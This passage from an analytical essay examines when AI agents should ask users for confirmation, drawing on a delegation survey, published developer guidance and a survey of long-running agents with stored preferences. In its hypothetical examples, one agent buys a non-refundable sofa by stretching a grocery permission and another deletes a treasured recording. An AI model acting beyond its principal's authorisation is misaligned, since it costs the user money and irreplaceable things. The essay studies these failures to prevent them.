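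It may seem odd that communication was near the top when the students were so wary about one email. But somebody can want an agent to write a whole email and still want to press "send". One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointment times but ask before confirming any of them. In written comments, 66% asked for help or guidance, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise people's wish to keep final authority, but only 8.8% of comments explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. (People who wanted no automation at all didn't get this question, so the comments leave out the most reluctant.)

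Trust was strongly associated with willingness to delegate, with each extra point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale going with about half a point more automation. Two questions came close to measuring stakes. They covered how much the result would affect the respondent's long-term well-being or identity, and how much the activity affected people they cared about. Neither answer predicted willingness to delegate after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust and the other factors. Stakes may still matter, because if people trust an agent less when more is at stake, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect of stakes.

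The survey can't show which features occur together. Wheeler and colleagues chose scenarios to cover everyday life, not to vary the features systematically, and each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings on average. They didn't ask how long a task would take or whether anyone could undo it.

Willingness to delegate a task is a poor guide to what an agent needs to know, as were the language models' ratings of which occupational tasks an agent could complete. People may refuse to delegate emotional support because the agent would have to know them intimately, or because they want to talk to a human. About 16% of comments asked the AI to adapt to the person's preferences, history or circumstances. These comments show what people want an agent to take into account, but nobody tested how much worse it would do without that knowledge.

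### When developers want agents to ask

Nobody has yet separated the four features, but developers still have to tell their models when to stop. OpenAI (2025) does this in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the assistant should identify actions that are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and ask the user about them "as appropriate". An assistant that understands the task may still make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The remedies for these mistakes include controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty.

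The instruction about questions doesn't name any of the four features as a reason to ask. Its test is whether a different assumption about the user would change the action, which is closer to the definition of value knowledge. Taken alone, this test would lead the agent to ask about recycled paper, because the choice of box depends on what the household would pay. The words "as appropriate" let the agent also consider that only a few pounds are at stake.

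Breadth and reversibility both matter for side effects, which are changes to things outside the task. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent following this could guess at the wording of a draft, because the draft affects nobody yet, but should take much more care before sending it.

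Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty. It opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

An agent's uncertainty about a preference may not match how much its action depends on that preference. In the rule for when to ask, qS > c, uncertainty corresponds to q, the chance of being wrong. Sensitivity to assumptions bears on S, because a mistaken assumption that wouldn't change the action does no harm. An agent may have no idea whether a household prefers blue or green packaging, but if the paper inside is identical, the question isn't worth asking. It is more dangerous for an agent to be confident in a wrong assumption that does affect its action. An agent that is sure nobody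 wants forty minutes of muffled noise will delete the recording without hesitation, even if it came from the owner's last walk with her father. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain would miss this mistake, but one that asks when its action is sensitive to an assumption could catch it, if it noticed that the deletion depended on an assumption about her.

### How a stored preference spreads

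An agent that works for someone over many months will store some of her answers so that it doesn't have to ask again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier sessions. It describes how routine interactions can gradually make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation. In its example, a preference for fast checkout builds up over many purchases until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation.

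Suppose a woman tells her agent to stop asking her to confirm the weekly groceries, which cost £60. If an order has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong, skipping the check loses her £1.20 on average. She finds being asked as bad as losing £2, so her instruction is sensible. The agent stores it as "prefers fast checkout" and later buys a non-refundable £900 sofa without asking, although the same 2% chance of error now means an average loss of £18. She would always have wanted to confirm a sofa, but the agent had kept only her conclusion about groceries and not the £2 figure behind it.

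This mistake is harder to avoid because the features tend to occur together. If everything she bought without confirmation was both cheap and easy to return, the agent can't tell from its records which of the two made her comfortable. It therefore can't tell from them how to handle an expensive purchase with free returns, or a cheap one that is final. A long and consistent history makes the agent more confident in the rule without showing where the rule stops applying.

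Ding and colleagues propose "scope non-expansion", the principle that a stored record shouldn't come to govern more than it originally covered. "Scope" here means the tasks, tools, people and times to which a record applies, not how many of the principal's concerns the agent knows about. They describe two systems that set such limits. One, CarMem, stores preferences only within declared categories, which would help if the category were "groceries" but not if it were "shopping". The other limits the agent's permissions for a single session to what the user says she intends, and the agent can narrow that limit but never widen it.

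Current tests give developers little reason to fix the problem. Ding and colleagues say that agents score higher on benchmarks for stored preferences when they follow those preferences more closely, and that no benchmark gives credit for correctly declining to apply one. Only 72 of the 435 works address what an agent has authority to do, and only 27 provide any way to roll back what an agent has stored or done. If the woman finds out about the sofa, she may be able to delete the stored preference but still not know which other purchases it affected.

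An agent may exceed its principal's limits even when it has a perfectly accurate record of them. Better knowledge of the principal's values can help only when the agent has misread those limits.
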